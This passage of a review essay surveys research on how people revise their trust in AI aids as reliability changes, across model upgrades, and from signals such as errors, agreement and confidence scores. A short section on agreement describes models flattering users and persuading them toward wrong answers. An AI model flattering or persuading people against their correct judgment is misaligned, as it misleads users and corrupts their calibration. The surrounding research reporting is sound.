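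People also varied a great deal. A rule with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of classifiable participants, depending on the condition, and it did particularly well when reliability dipped only from 90% to 70%. A slow decline in the average after such a dip may therefore combine some people who reacted sharply with others who didn't react.

The glass-inspection and ship-classification experiments also gave different results on whether behavior follows belief. Yu and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 between trust and reliance late in each block. But they correlated group averages smoothed over 10 trials, which hide how individuals differ. Their measure of reliance also counted people who consistently did the opposite of what the aid recommended as fully reliant. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted advice more often when they thought it more reliable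 than their own judgment, but that perceived reliability and acceptance diverged after a period of poor advice. So even if trust and reliance are correlated while a system's performance is stable, one may not indicate the other after performance changes.

### Do failures count for too much?

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. On a scale from 0 to 1, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32, and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by only 0.203, and a fifth added almost nothing.

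*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* found a similar pattern with displays that automated vehicles use to signal to pedestrians. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after participants used a working display, then fell to 4.04, below its initial level, after they experienced malfunctions. All participants used the working display first, so the order may have added to the drop.

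Some of this asymmetry is good reasoning, although researchers often treat it as a bias. Suppose a user wants to know whether an aid is 90% or 70% reliable. A failure is three times as likely from the worse aid, while a success is only about 1.3 times as likely from the better one, so it takes more than four successes to cancel out one failure. Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment came close to this, since four successes in a row raised their trust only slightly more than one failure lowered it. It may also be reasonable that a third consecutive failure did more damage than the first, because a run of failures is much harder to put down to chance.

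There is evidence that people give an AI's failures more weight than their informativeness alone would explain. Guo and Yang's model already accounts for unexpected failures being more informative, but it still had to give failures extra weight for most participants.

Extra weight on failures could explain why trust fell early on in the first Dalhousie group, whose aid was improving, but not why it kept falling. With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights, trust would settle at about 29% for an aid that is right half the time. But it should then have risen as the failures became rarer and finally stopped.

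### Familiarity and first impressions

Yu and colleagues also found that each failure lowered trust less as people gained experience with an aid, which they call the "inertia of trust". The effect of each success grew for a while before it shrank. Each aid's reliability stayed the same throughout its 30 trials, so smaller revisions were mostly sensible. They could become a problem if an aid later changed without notice, but the experiment did not test that.

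Inertia alone does not explain the Dalhousie result either. A participant who counted all outcomes equally would have estimated the improving aid's accuracy at 50% after the first block, 70% after the fifth and 75% at the end. The final estimate would have been far too low for an aid that had become perfect, but the estimates would still have risen.

The researchers suggest that the bad start may have led people to disregard the aid for the rest of the experiment. This fits the falling trust and the higher ratings from the group that started at 70%. It fits the accuracy results less well, because people did better as the aid improved, so they can't have ignored it completely. They may have kept using the aid when they were unsure but stopped thinking about how good it was.

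Other work suggests that people can recover from a bad start when the errors are easy to check. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people look for housing in three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants searched for two homes that met a list of requirements, and could ask a system for a suggestion. The system was either right or wrong for the whole session, and the researchers tested all eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions. Participants could open a suggested listing to see whether it met the requirements. Among those who asked for a suggestion, 62% submitted it in sessions when it was right and 15% when it was wrong.

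When two good sessions followed a bad first one, trust rose from the first session to the second and again from the second to the third. People whose system was right only in the first session trusted it more, on average across all three sessions, than people whose system was right only in the last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter.

However, average trust favours early successes, because a good first session can raise all three ratings while a good third session can raise only one. This would be true even if people gave every session the same weight. Comparing trust at the end would be fairer. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups that had two good sessions and one bad one, whether the bad session came first, second or third.

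First impressions therefore seem to persist in some settings, most clearly in the Dalhousie experiment with feedback, but they are not permanent. The housing task differed from the colour task in many ways, including the days between sessions and how easily people could check a suggestion, and nobody has yet tested the effect of each difference separately.

### Noticing a decline that nobody announces

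Trust ratings don't show whether people missed a change or noticed it but thought it unimportant. To measure noticing directly, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. Each person went through 12 scenarios. They first learned the aid's normal performance over at least 60 trials, then checked another 100 of its outputs and pressed a button if they thought its reliability had dropped. The aid's reliability began at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

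Participants were slow to notice small losses in reliability. After 40 outputs, it took a loss of about 10 points to give a 50% chance that a participant had reported a decline. After 100 outputs, it took a loss of only 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% reliability and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. Tan and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that high initial reliability makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance.

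That is only part of the story. The coefficients of their model also imply how often a typical participant would report a decline within 100 outputs when there was none:

| Actual loss of reliability | Reported a decline, aid began at 75% | Reported a decline, aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the less reliable aid caught more of the 5-point declines, but they also raised over three times as many false alarms. People with the more reliable aid were slower to report a decline but better at telling whether one had really occurred. Extra errors stand out more against a good record, because a fall from 90% to 85% increases the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases it by only a fifth.

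These figures are probably optimistic for everyday use. Unlike someone using a chatbot for everyday work, the participants knew that a decline was possible, checked every output and had a button for reporting a decline.

People with less evidence can be too quick to see a change. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. Once a student felt they understood how reliable the robot was, its reliability rose, fell or stayed the same. The students watched a median of five to seven more sorts before deciding which had happened. They were right in 67% of cases when reliability had changed by 50 points and in 48% when it had changed by 25. When it had not changed, they were right in only 36%, hardly better than the 33% expected from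 guessing.

Furuya and colleagues argue that the students would have done much better by simply counting the robot's successes. They calculate that when its success rate rose from 50% to 75%, a person who inferred a rise from at least four successes in six sorts would have detected the change 83% of the time, compared with the students' 50%. But that person would also have wrongly inferred a rise in 34% of cases when the rate stayed at 50%. Six observations are too few for any rule to work well. Students who watched for longer tended to be more accurate.

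The robot experiment found no significant difference between how quickly people noticed declines and improvements. This is consistent with the finding that failures reduce trust more than successes raise it, because noticing a change is separate from deciding how much it matters. With only 20 students, the experiment may also have missed a modest difference.

Together, the two experiments don't show that people are generally too slow or too quick to notice change. The scratch inspectors had a long time to learn what was normal. The students chose when to stop learning about the robot, stopped again after a handful of sorts, and saw a change in most of their trials. How long people have observed a system and whether they expect it to change probably both affect how quickly they notice a change.

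### Telling people to stay sceptical

The colour task is a poor model of much real work. It has two possible answers, the image disappears almost at once, and the recommendation contains nothing to inspect. A doctor or programmer can sometimes recognise a bad answer from its content, and missing one may have much worse consequences than losing a small bonus. The Dalhousie results may therefore apply more to people who can't evaluate individual recommendations than to people who can.

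In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 people, at Paderborn University in Germany and online, either sorted geometric shapes by rules or tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. They first did the task alone, then had a second session with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and then 90% again for three blocks. Some participants were told to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others received a more neutral description that told them to make use of it.

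Participants' performance fell when the advice got worse and recovered when it improved, going from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 and back to 2.0 on the standard index of sensitivity. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, the fall is roughly from 84% correct to 75%. Seeing more errors did not make participants better at using the advice afterwards, although the researchers had hoped it would.

The effect on trust is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract says that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice worsened, and the signs of the published regression coefficients agree. The results, discussion and conclusion say the opposite. These statements don't settle which direction is right, so the result should not count as evidence that people trust a worsening AI more. According to the discussion, ratings changed little when the quality of the advice first dropped,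 from 90% to 75%, and did not return to their earlier level after it recovered.

The sceptical instruction didn't help overall, though it seemed to in one of the four versions of the experiment. Advice improved sensitivity by 0.85 among people who had received the instruction and by 0.89 among those who had not, a difference small enough to be chance. People who had received the instruction gained slightly less from correct advice and were hardly any better protected from wrong advice.

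A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every answer but doesn't help them work out which ones are wrong. Peters and Scharlau compare this to the disclaimers that chatbots show before a conversation. They also cite an experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance, so the timing or wording may matter. They suggest that distrust might be more useful to experts, who are more likely to feel it at the right moment. Their experiment could not test this because the participants had no established expertise in the tasks.

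## When a model is replaced by a new version

In most of the experiments above, an aid became more or less accurate, but participants had little chance to learn which cases it got wrong. People who use a real model for months often learn this and check some kinds of answer more carefully than others. When the maker replaces that model with a better one, what they learned can go out of date, and they may let more mistakes through than before.

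### Why a better model can make its users do worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may keep following its predictions for those patients.

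Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 88, including only 72 of the original 80. Compatibility is then 72/80, or 0.9. Of the new model's 12 errors, four are on cases the old model also got wrong, and eight are on cases the old model got right, which users had learned not to check.

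How much harm this does depends on the user. Here are three imaginary ones:

| User | Errors missed with the old model | Errors missed with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 20 | 12 |
| Checks only the 20 cases the old model got wrong, and checks them perfectly | 0 | 8 |
| Recognises 90% of wrong answers on sight | 2 | 1.2 |

After an upgrade, a user who knows the old model's weak spots still misses fewer errors than one who accepts every answer, but the upgrade harms only the first user. People learn those weak spots by using the tool, whereas domain expertise that lets a person recognise a wrong answer keeps its value when the model changes.

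The experienced user's checks also give a misleading picture of the new model. On the 20 cases this user checks, the old model was always wrong and the new one is right 16 times. That looks like a large improvement, and the user might sensibly decide to check less, despite having no evidence about the other 80 cases. A user who then stopped checking altogether would miss all 12 errors.

An update can be bad even when its compatibility score is high. In the doctor's case, suppose the new version errs in 2 of every 100 cases, all of them patients the old version got right. Compatibility is still 93/95, or 0.98, because a model with so few errors cannot score much lower. Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right, although they write that it is 0 if all the errors are new. A more useful warning sign is the share of the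 new version's errors that the old one did not make, which is 8 in 12 in the worked example and 100% in the doctor's case.

The score also doesn't account for differences between users. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a second measure, "local" compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the model, because a new error does little damage in a case the user would have checked anyway.

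### What the experiments on updates found

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test whether incompatible updates harm people's results. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers could accept the recommendation or have the computer work out the right answer, in which case they neither earned nor lost money. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

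Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors (a compatible update), so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it also introduced new errors (an incompatible update). Workers did better with a compatible update than with no update, but worse with an incompatible one, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to learn again where it failed.

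Performance settled once they had done so. Real users may take longer, because the game showed workers the result of every decision, while a doctor who follows a wrong prediction may learn of the mistake weeks later or never. But the game's penalties were steep, and milder ones would have made the incompatible update less harmful.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how often ordinary retraining makes a model fail on cases it used to get right. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models were better overall, but they got between 24% and 60% of the old models' correct cases wrong (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). Training on 25 times as much data is a bigger change than many updates make, so these figures may not be typical.

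Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing errors during training on cases the old model got right. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, this improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but increasing compatibility further eventually made the new model less accurate. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how quickly users would learn the new pattern of errors, which the simulations could not measure.

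Another approach is to help users see what changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 online participants train a simulated agent that had to collect coloured balls on a grid and avoid lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system switched to whichever of several ready-made versions best fitted the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse.

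Some participants saw both versions on the board where they had just given feedback. They rejected only 42% of the updates that made the agent worse across a range of boards. Others saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues link the poor result to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps. That probably played a part, but the demonstration was also misleading. Among participants who received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the user had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average across boards. So at least a quarter of the updates that didn't help overall did help on that board, and a careful person judging by it would have accepted them too.

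The same thing can happen when someone tries a new chatbot on a few favourite questions. If the new version answers those better, that is little evidence that it will answer other questions better. Participants in the grid experiment didn't seem to notice this limitation, since they were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration.

### Language models change in more ways than accuracy

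Bansal and colleagues' classifiers always gave an answer. A language model can also respond with "I don't know", and a new version may do so more or less often than the old one.

For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the bold model gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and the cautious one 4% of the time. The rest of the time, both respond "I don't know."

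| Out of 100 questions | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| No answer | 16.4 | 38.4 |
| Chance that a given answer is right | 72% | 97% |

A person who moved from the cautious model to the bold one would get just as many right answers and almost 15 times as many wrong ones. If both models answered the same 60 questions correctly, the compatibility score would be a perfect 1, because the bold model would be right wherever the cautious one had been. Nearly all the new errors would be on questions the cautious model had not answered. Someone used to the cautious model has learned to expect that an answer is nearly always right, and that expectation would be wrong for the bold model.

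How much a user should respond to a new version depends on how well they can check its answers. With the illustrative costs used earlier and a loss of 100 per missed error, the expert should check answers from both models. The non-expert should accept the cautious model's answers but start checking the bold model's, and so has more to change. A user who looked only at the number of correct answers would miss a change in how often the next version guesses rather than declines to answer.

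A new version can lead to more mistakes even if it gets nothing wrong that the old one got right, because people may use it for more tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. After seeing the stronger model solve multivariable problems, the same user may rely on it for all their mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

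### Guessing what a new model can do

Users can't test a new version on everything, so they have to generalise from what they have seen. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

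For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations for the other. When their expectations did change, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model to predict it fairly well. According to that model, people were more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A right answer to an easy question barely changed their expectations for a hard one, but a wrong answer lowered them.

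Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted expectations with what eight language models could do. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst for a user who required 99% confidence, because its successes led people to expect too much on other questions. But the models differed little at that level, with scores between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison also used predictions of how people would react to a single answer, while real users see many.

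Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such errors because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for an AI. The assumption works well for other people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. But when Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems in August 2023, it got 82% right and did about equally well on the problems humans found easy and the ones they found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a human's answers. They also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

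People can keep making this assumption even after a lot of experience. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. The researchers had picked problems so that the AI was right on 66% of both the easy and the hard ones, while humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants would therefore do best by giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

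When the AI had a name and a chatty, humanlike presentation, 55% of participants ended up with the best plan and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best plan and 15% gave it every problem. Giving the AI every problem was a fairly small mistake. On ten problems of each type, it would lead to about 1.2 fewer correct answers on average than the best plan, while refusing the AI altogether would lead to 4.3 fewer.

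People can also reject a useful system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real failures by a parenting chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were understandable misreadings of the question and others were bizarre. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones.

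These results suggest that people may misjudge an upgrade in two ways. They may trust a new model with easy jobs it does badly because it solved a famously hard problem. A model that gets a simple spelling question wrong may also lose users who would have benefited from it. In a theoretical model of a technology that keeps improving, Dreyfuss and Raux find that people who expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI adopt the technology too late, and then use it for too much. Nobody has tested that prediction on a real series of releases. The link between human and AI difficulty may also have changed since 2023, which would make people's expectations more or less accurate.

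### Whether beliefs carry over

Users of a general-purpose chatbot face the same problem when they switch tasks as when a new version replaces the model, because its past performance may not apply. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their impression of an AI from one task to the next. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for that impression, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict what people expected on the next one.

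These impressions affected how much people relied on the AI. Those who expected it to be right were more likely to let it answer, and those who were confident in their own ability were less likely to, even when they thought as well of the AI as others did.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier study, similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They never formed a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

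In their later reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their stated belief when an outcome differed more from what they expected. Users could therefore easily miss improvements in a new version. A user who already expects a right answer learns little from getting one. They would learn more from seeing the new version do something the old one couldn't, but they won't see that if they have stopped asking for it.

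None of these experiments replaced the AI with a new version, so we can only guess how much trust people carry over from one release to the next. Carrying over some trust is sensible because successive versions usually have a lot in common. But a new version number might prompt people to reassess the AI from scratch, which a change of task does not.

### How users reacted to real upgrades

The best-documented upgrade is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had been out for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), so by then many people had used it for a long time. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

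OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 as better at software engineering and less prone to making things up, but many users cared more that it no longer behaved like the model they knew, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest against GPT-4o's removal. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion. Others came from people who had built their work around it, one of whom called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

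Such reactions may be well calibrated. A person who needed a warm conversation partner or a familiar writing assistant could correctly judge that GPT-5 served them less well. Some users did comment on changed error patterns. One comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described GPT-5 as uneven, better than the old model at some tasks and behind competitors at others.

Users may also notice that a model has changed but be wrong about how. Many complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by assessing successive GPT models and, as its title indicates, did not find that the difference was a loss of empathy.

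The GPT-5 protest was unusual for a new release. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025, and used a language model to classify those about a single AI as positive, neutral or negative. They compared the periods just before and after each release. Opinion of OpenAI's models fell around GPT-5 and recovered with GPT-5.1, but across all of the company's releases it changed only slightly on average, with the share of positive posts rising by 0.9 percentage points and the share of negative ones falling by 0.5. After Anthropic's releases, the positive share rose by an average of 3.0 points and the negative share fell by 4.4, partly because of enthusiasm for its coding tool, Claude Code.

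Sentiment fell most sharply with DeepSeek's R1, when the share of positive posts dropped by 8.1 points and the share of negative posts rose by 16.0. People praised its engineering but complained about censorship, reliability and difficulty getting access. A release can therefore impress people and still make the discussion more hostile. It can also draw in new posters, so a change in the average doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. People who complain about a model may also keep using it as before.

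### Experts and non-experts

None of this research compares how experts and non-experts respond to the same new version. Bansal and colleagues assigned the correct answers at random so that nobody could become an expert at the task. Solomon and colleagues note that their participants were not domain experts. Vafa and colleagues studied people's expectations in aggregate and left differences between individuals to later work. The Reddit analysis sorts posts by model and sentiment but does not measure what the posters knew.

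The experiment by Biswas and colleagues comes closest to comparing experts with non-experts. It measured AI literacy with a self-rating questionnaire. People with higher scores expected the AI to be more accurate before seeing it do anything, but the scores did not reliably predict how often they let it answer. Accounting for literacy also left the average carry-over between tasks almost unchanged, so carry-over did not appear only because some people rate every AI highly. Finding out whether people who know more about AI carry over less would require comparing the size of the carry-over at different levels of literacy.

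## The signals people use to update

Few users see a list of what a new version gets wrong, so they judge it from what they can observe, such as a discovered error, a percentage beside an answer, a confident tone or a notice that the model has changed. A signal helps users recognize a change only if it differs after the system changes and they interpret the difference correctly. Some of the most influential signals barely change when a system gets worse.

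### Visible errors and feedback

An error gives users direct evidence against a system if they recognise it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this recognition matters. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched answers.

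In the first experiment, students saw the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students switched if the model had always been right before, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students never saw the right answers, and the corresponding figures were 90% and 89%.

Switching was easy in those experiments because the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, 67% gave up their right answer after four good conversations and 21% after four bad ones. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 67% had some reason to switch, since the model had just been right about two questions on which they were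 confidently wrong. But the result also shows that a good record makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer when a system suddenly fails.

Students who received no feedback could sometimes recognize a bad argument. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted false arguments relied on the model just as much at the end. They seem to have judged each argument separately without revising their view of the model.

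In ordinary use, people react to errors in very different ways. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of users said that "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, had not changed their trust, while 20% said their trust was slightly lower and 31% said it was much lower. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because someone who already expected occasional errors learns little from one more. Some of those who lost a lot of trust had not known that chatbots make things up.

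Programming students in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) more often reported that their trust rose soon after trying an assistant and fell after longer use. Earlier experience with the same kind of tool made no significant difference. This is evidence against the simple view that people with more tool experience revise their trust faster, although the students were all fairly new to programming compared with professionals.

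Domain experts can supply some of this feedback themselves, but when they reject a bad answer, they also need to lower their trust in the system, which the students mostly did not do.

### Agreement with the user's own view

People who get no feedback can still judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, but Jones and colleagues' design removed this signal. Each student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, so the agreement rate was 50% however reliable the AI was. The finding that students failed to learn without feedback therefore applies best to questions on which users do no better than guessing. How often an AI agrees with experts depends more on how reliable it is, so experts might have learned more.

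Agreement is not a useful signal if a model agrees in order to please. An update that made a model more flattering would make it agree more often with everyone, which would look the same as an improvement. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, though this is a correlation. An expert can test for flattery by proposing an answer they know is wrong and seeing whether the model agrees.

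### Confidence scores

Some systems show a confidence score with each answer. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. An update can make the scores poorly calibrated without changing overall accuracy.

*Learning to Trust* tested whether people can learn to correct for misleading AI confidence scores. Its 200 participants watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's verdict on which colour had more dots, and judged whether the verdict was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could rely only on the AI's confidence score and the feedback after each of the 50 trials. The AI was right half the time. One group saw sensible scores, another saw scores that were too high, and a third saw scores that were too low. For the fourth group, a high score meant the AI was probably wrong.

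| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The study's model assumes that a person turns a stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* that the AI is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI and *w* is the weight they give to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. Both numbers change after each trial in proportion to the gap between *v* and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). The weight changes more when the score was further from 50%.

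At the start, a person with the average values would read a score of 60% as roughly a 70% chance that the AI was right. By the end, the average person in the group with inflated scores would read it as about a 32% chance. This correction was large but still too small, because the AI was right on only about 1% of answers with that score.

In the reversed group, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn. The non-learners' *w* ended near zero, so they had come to treat the scores as meaningless, while the learners' *w* fell to −2.15. After the AI made an error, the learners adjusted *w* at more than 30 times the non-learners' rate.

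Real scores would be harder to learn from than the ones in this study, which separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who interpreted them perfectly could have judged 97% of trials correctly. No participant's scores changed partway through. The reversed group comes closest to a test of revision, because people arrived expecting a high score to mean a right answer and had to unlearn it.

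In Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label fitted the answer (high confidence when right or low when wrong), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading.

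Each participant saw both fitting and misleading labels from the same AI, so the study shows how much damage a misleading label does in a single case, not how people respond when a whole system becomes badly calibrated. More worryingly, participants rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points more useful than low-confidence advice on a four-point scale, but rated advice with a fitting label only 0.12 points more useful than advice with a misleading one.

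People seldom notice unaided when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people used an AI that recognised cities in photographs with 70% accuracy. Its average confidence score was 60% (underconfident), 70% or 80% (overconfident). After 10 practice photos without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought its scores were about right.

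In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About 75% of those with a badly calibrated AI then described its calibration correctly, though this partly tests whether they remembered what they had been told. Their trust in the AI's accuracy fell, although its accuracy had not changed. It fell even among people who had learned that the AI was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested. Trust did not fall significantly among people who received the same feedback about a well-calibrated AI, so seeing the AI's errors doesn't explain the drop. Users of the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, and the AI's help improved their accuracy no more than before.

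*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how people respond when an AI's confidence scores are wrong for a while. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI had answered a question correctly. After 10 ordinary questions, one group saw five confident but wrong answers, followed by 45 ordinary questions. Their bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors, and they were still betting less over the last 20 questions. Five hesitant but correct answers had a smaller effect.

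Both kinds of mismatch were equally clear signs of a change, because before the change the AI had never been wrong with a score above 55% or right with a score below 45%. People still reacted more to the failures. Because they were cautious afterwards, they earned only 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the other group. But they had some reason to suspect that a system that had failed once might fail again.

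None of these experiments compared experts with non-experts. In principle, experts have an advantage because seeing a high score on an answer they know is wrong gives them reason to trust the scores less.

### Stated accuracy and disclosed limits

Users can compare a system's stated accuracy with their own experience. Suppose a maker reports that its system is right 95% of the time, and a user finds four errors in 20 answers. If the system were still 95% accurate on that user's questions, four or more errors would occur in only about one in 60 sets of 20 answers. The comparison works only if the user can recognise the errors and the maker's tests resemble the user's work.

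In practice, people don't seem to adopt an AI's stated accuracy or learn much beyond it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 UK adults 15 predictions from an AI that classified skin lesions as harmless or cancerous. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Participants were all told the AI's overall accuracy beforehand but never learned which predictions were right. During the introduction, some saw no example predictions, others saw confident or unconfident ones, and one group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the result a lot.

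People who saw the warning gave different case-by-case ratings from the group that saw no examples, but their ratings did not differ reliably from those of the groups that saw examples without a warning. The examples may therefore account for part of the difference. There was no sign that trust came to match performance better over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read beforehand. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction explained 5.4%. They also measured the gap between each person's trust ratings and the AI's performance on that person's set. The set explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction about 3%. These figures overstate how much more the cases mattered, because the AI's performance differed between sets, so the gap would have differed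 even if everyone had given identical ratings.

Neither people's scores on a test of AI knowledge nor their scores on a test of the warning signs of skin cancer predicted their trust, but their general tendency to trust AI did. However, the AI knowledge test was too unreliable to show whether knowledge of AI predicts trust.

The warning was also hard to use, because a person looking at one image cannot tell whether a small rotation would have changed the prediction. It resembles the instruction to stay sceptical, which did not help people in Peters and Scharlau's experiment. Users would find it easier to act on a limit they can recognise in the case before them, such as "not tested on children".

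### Explanations and evidence

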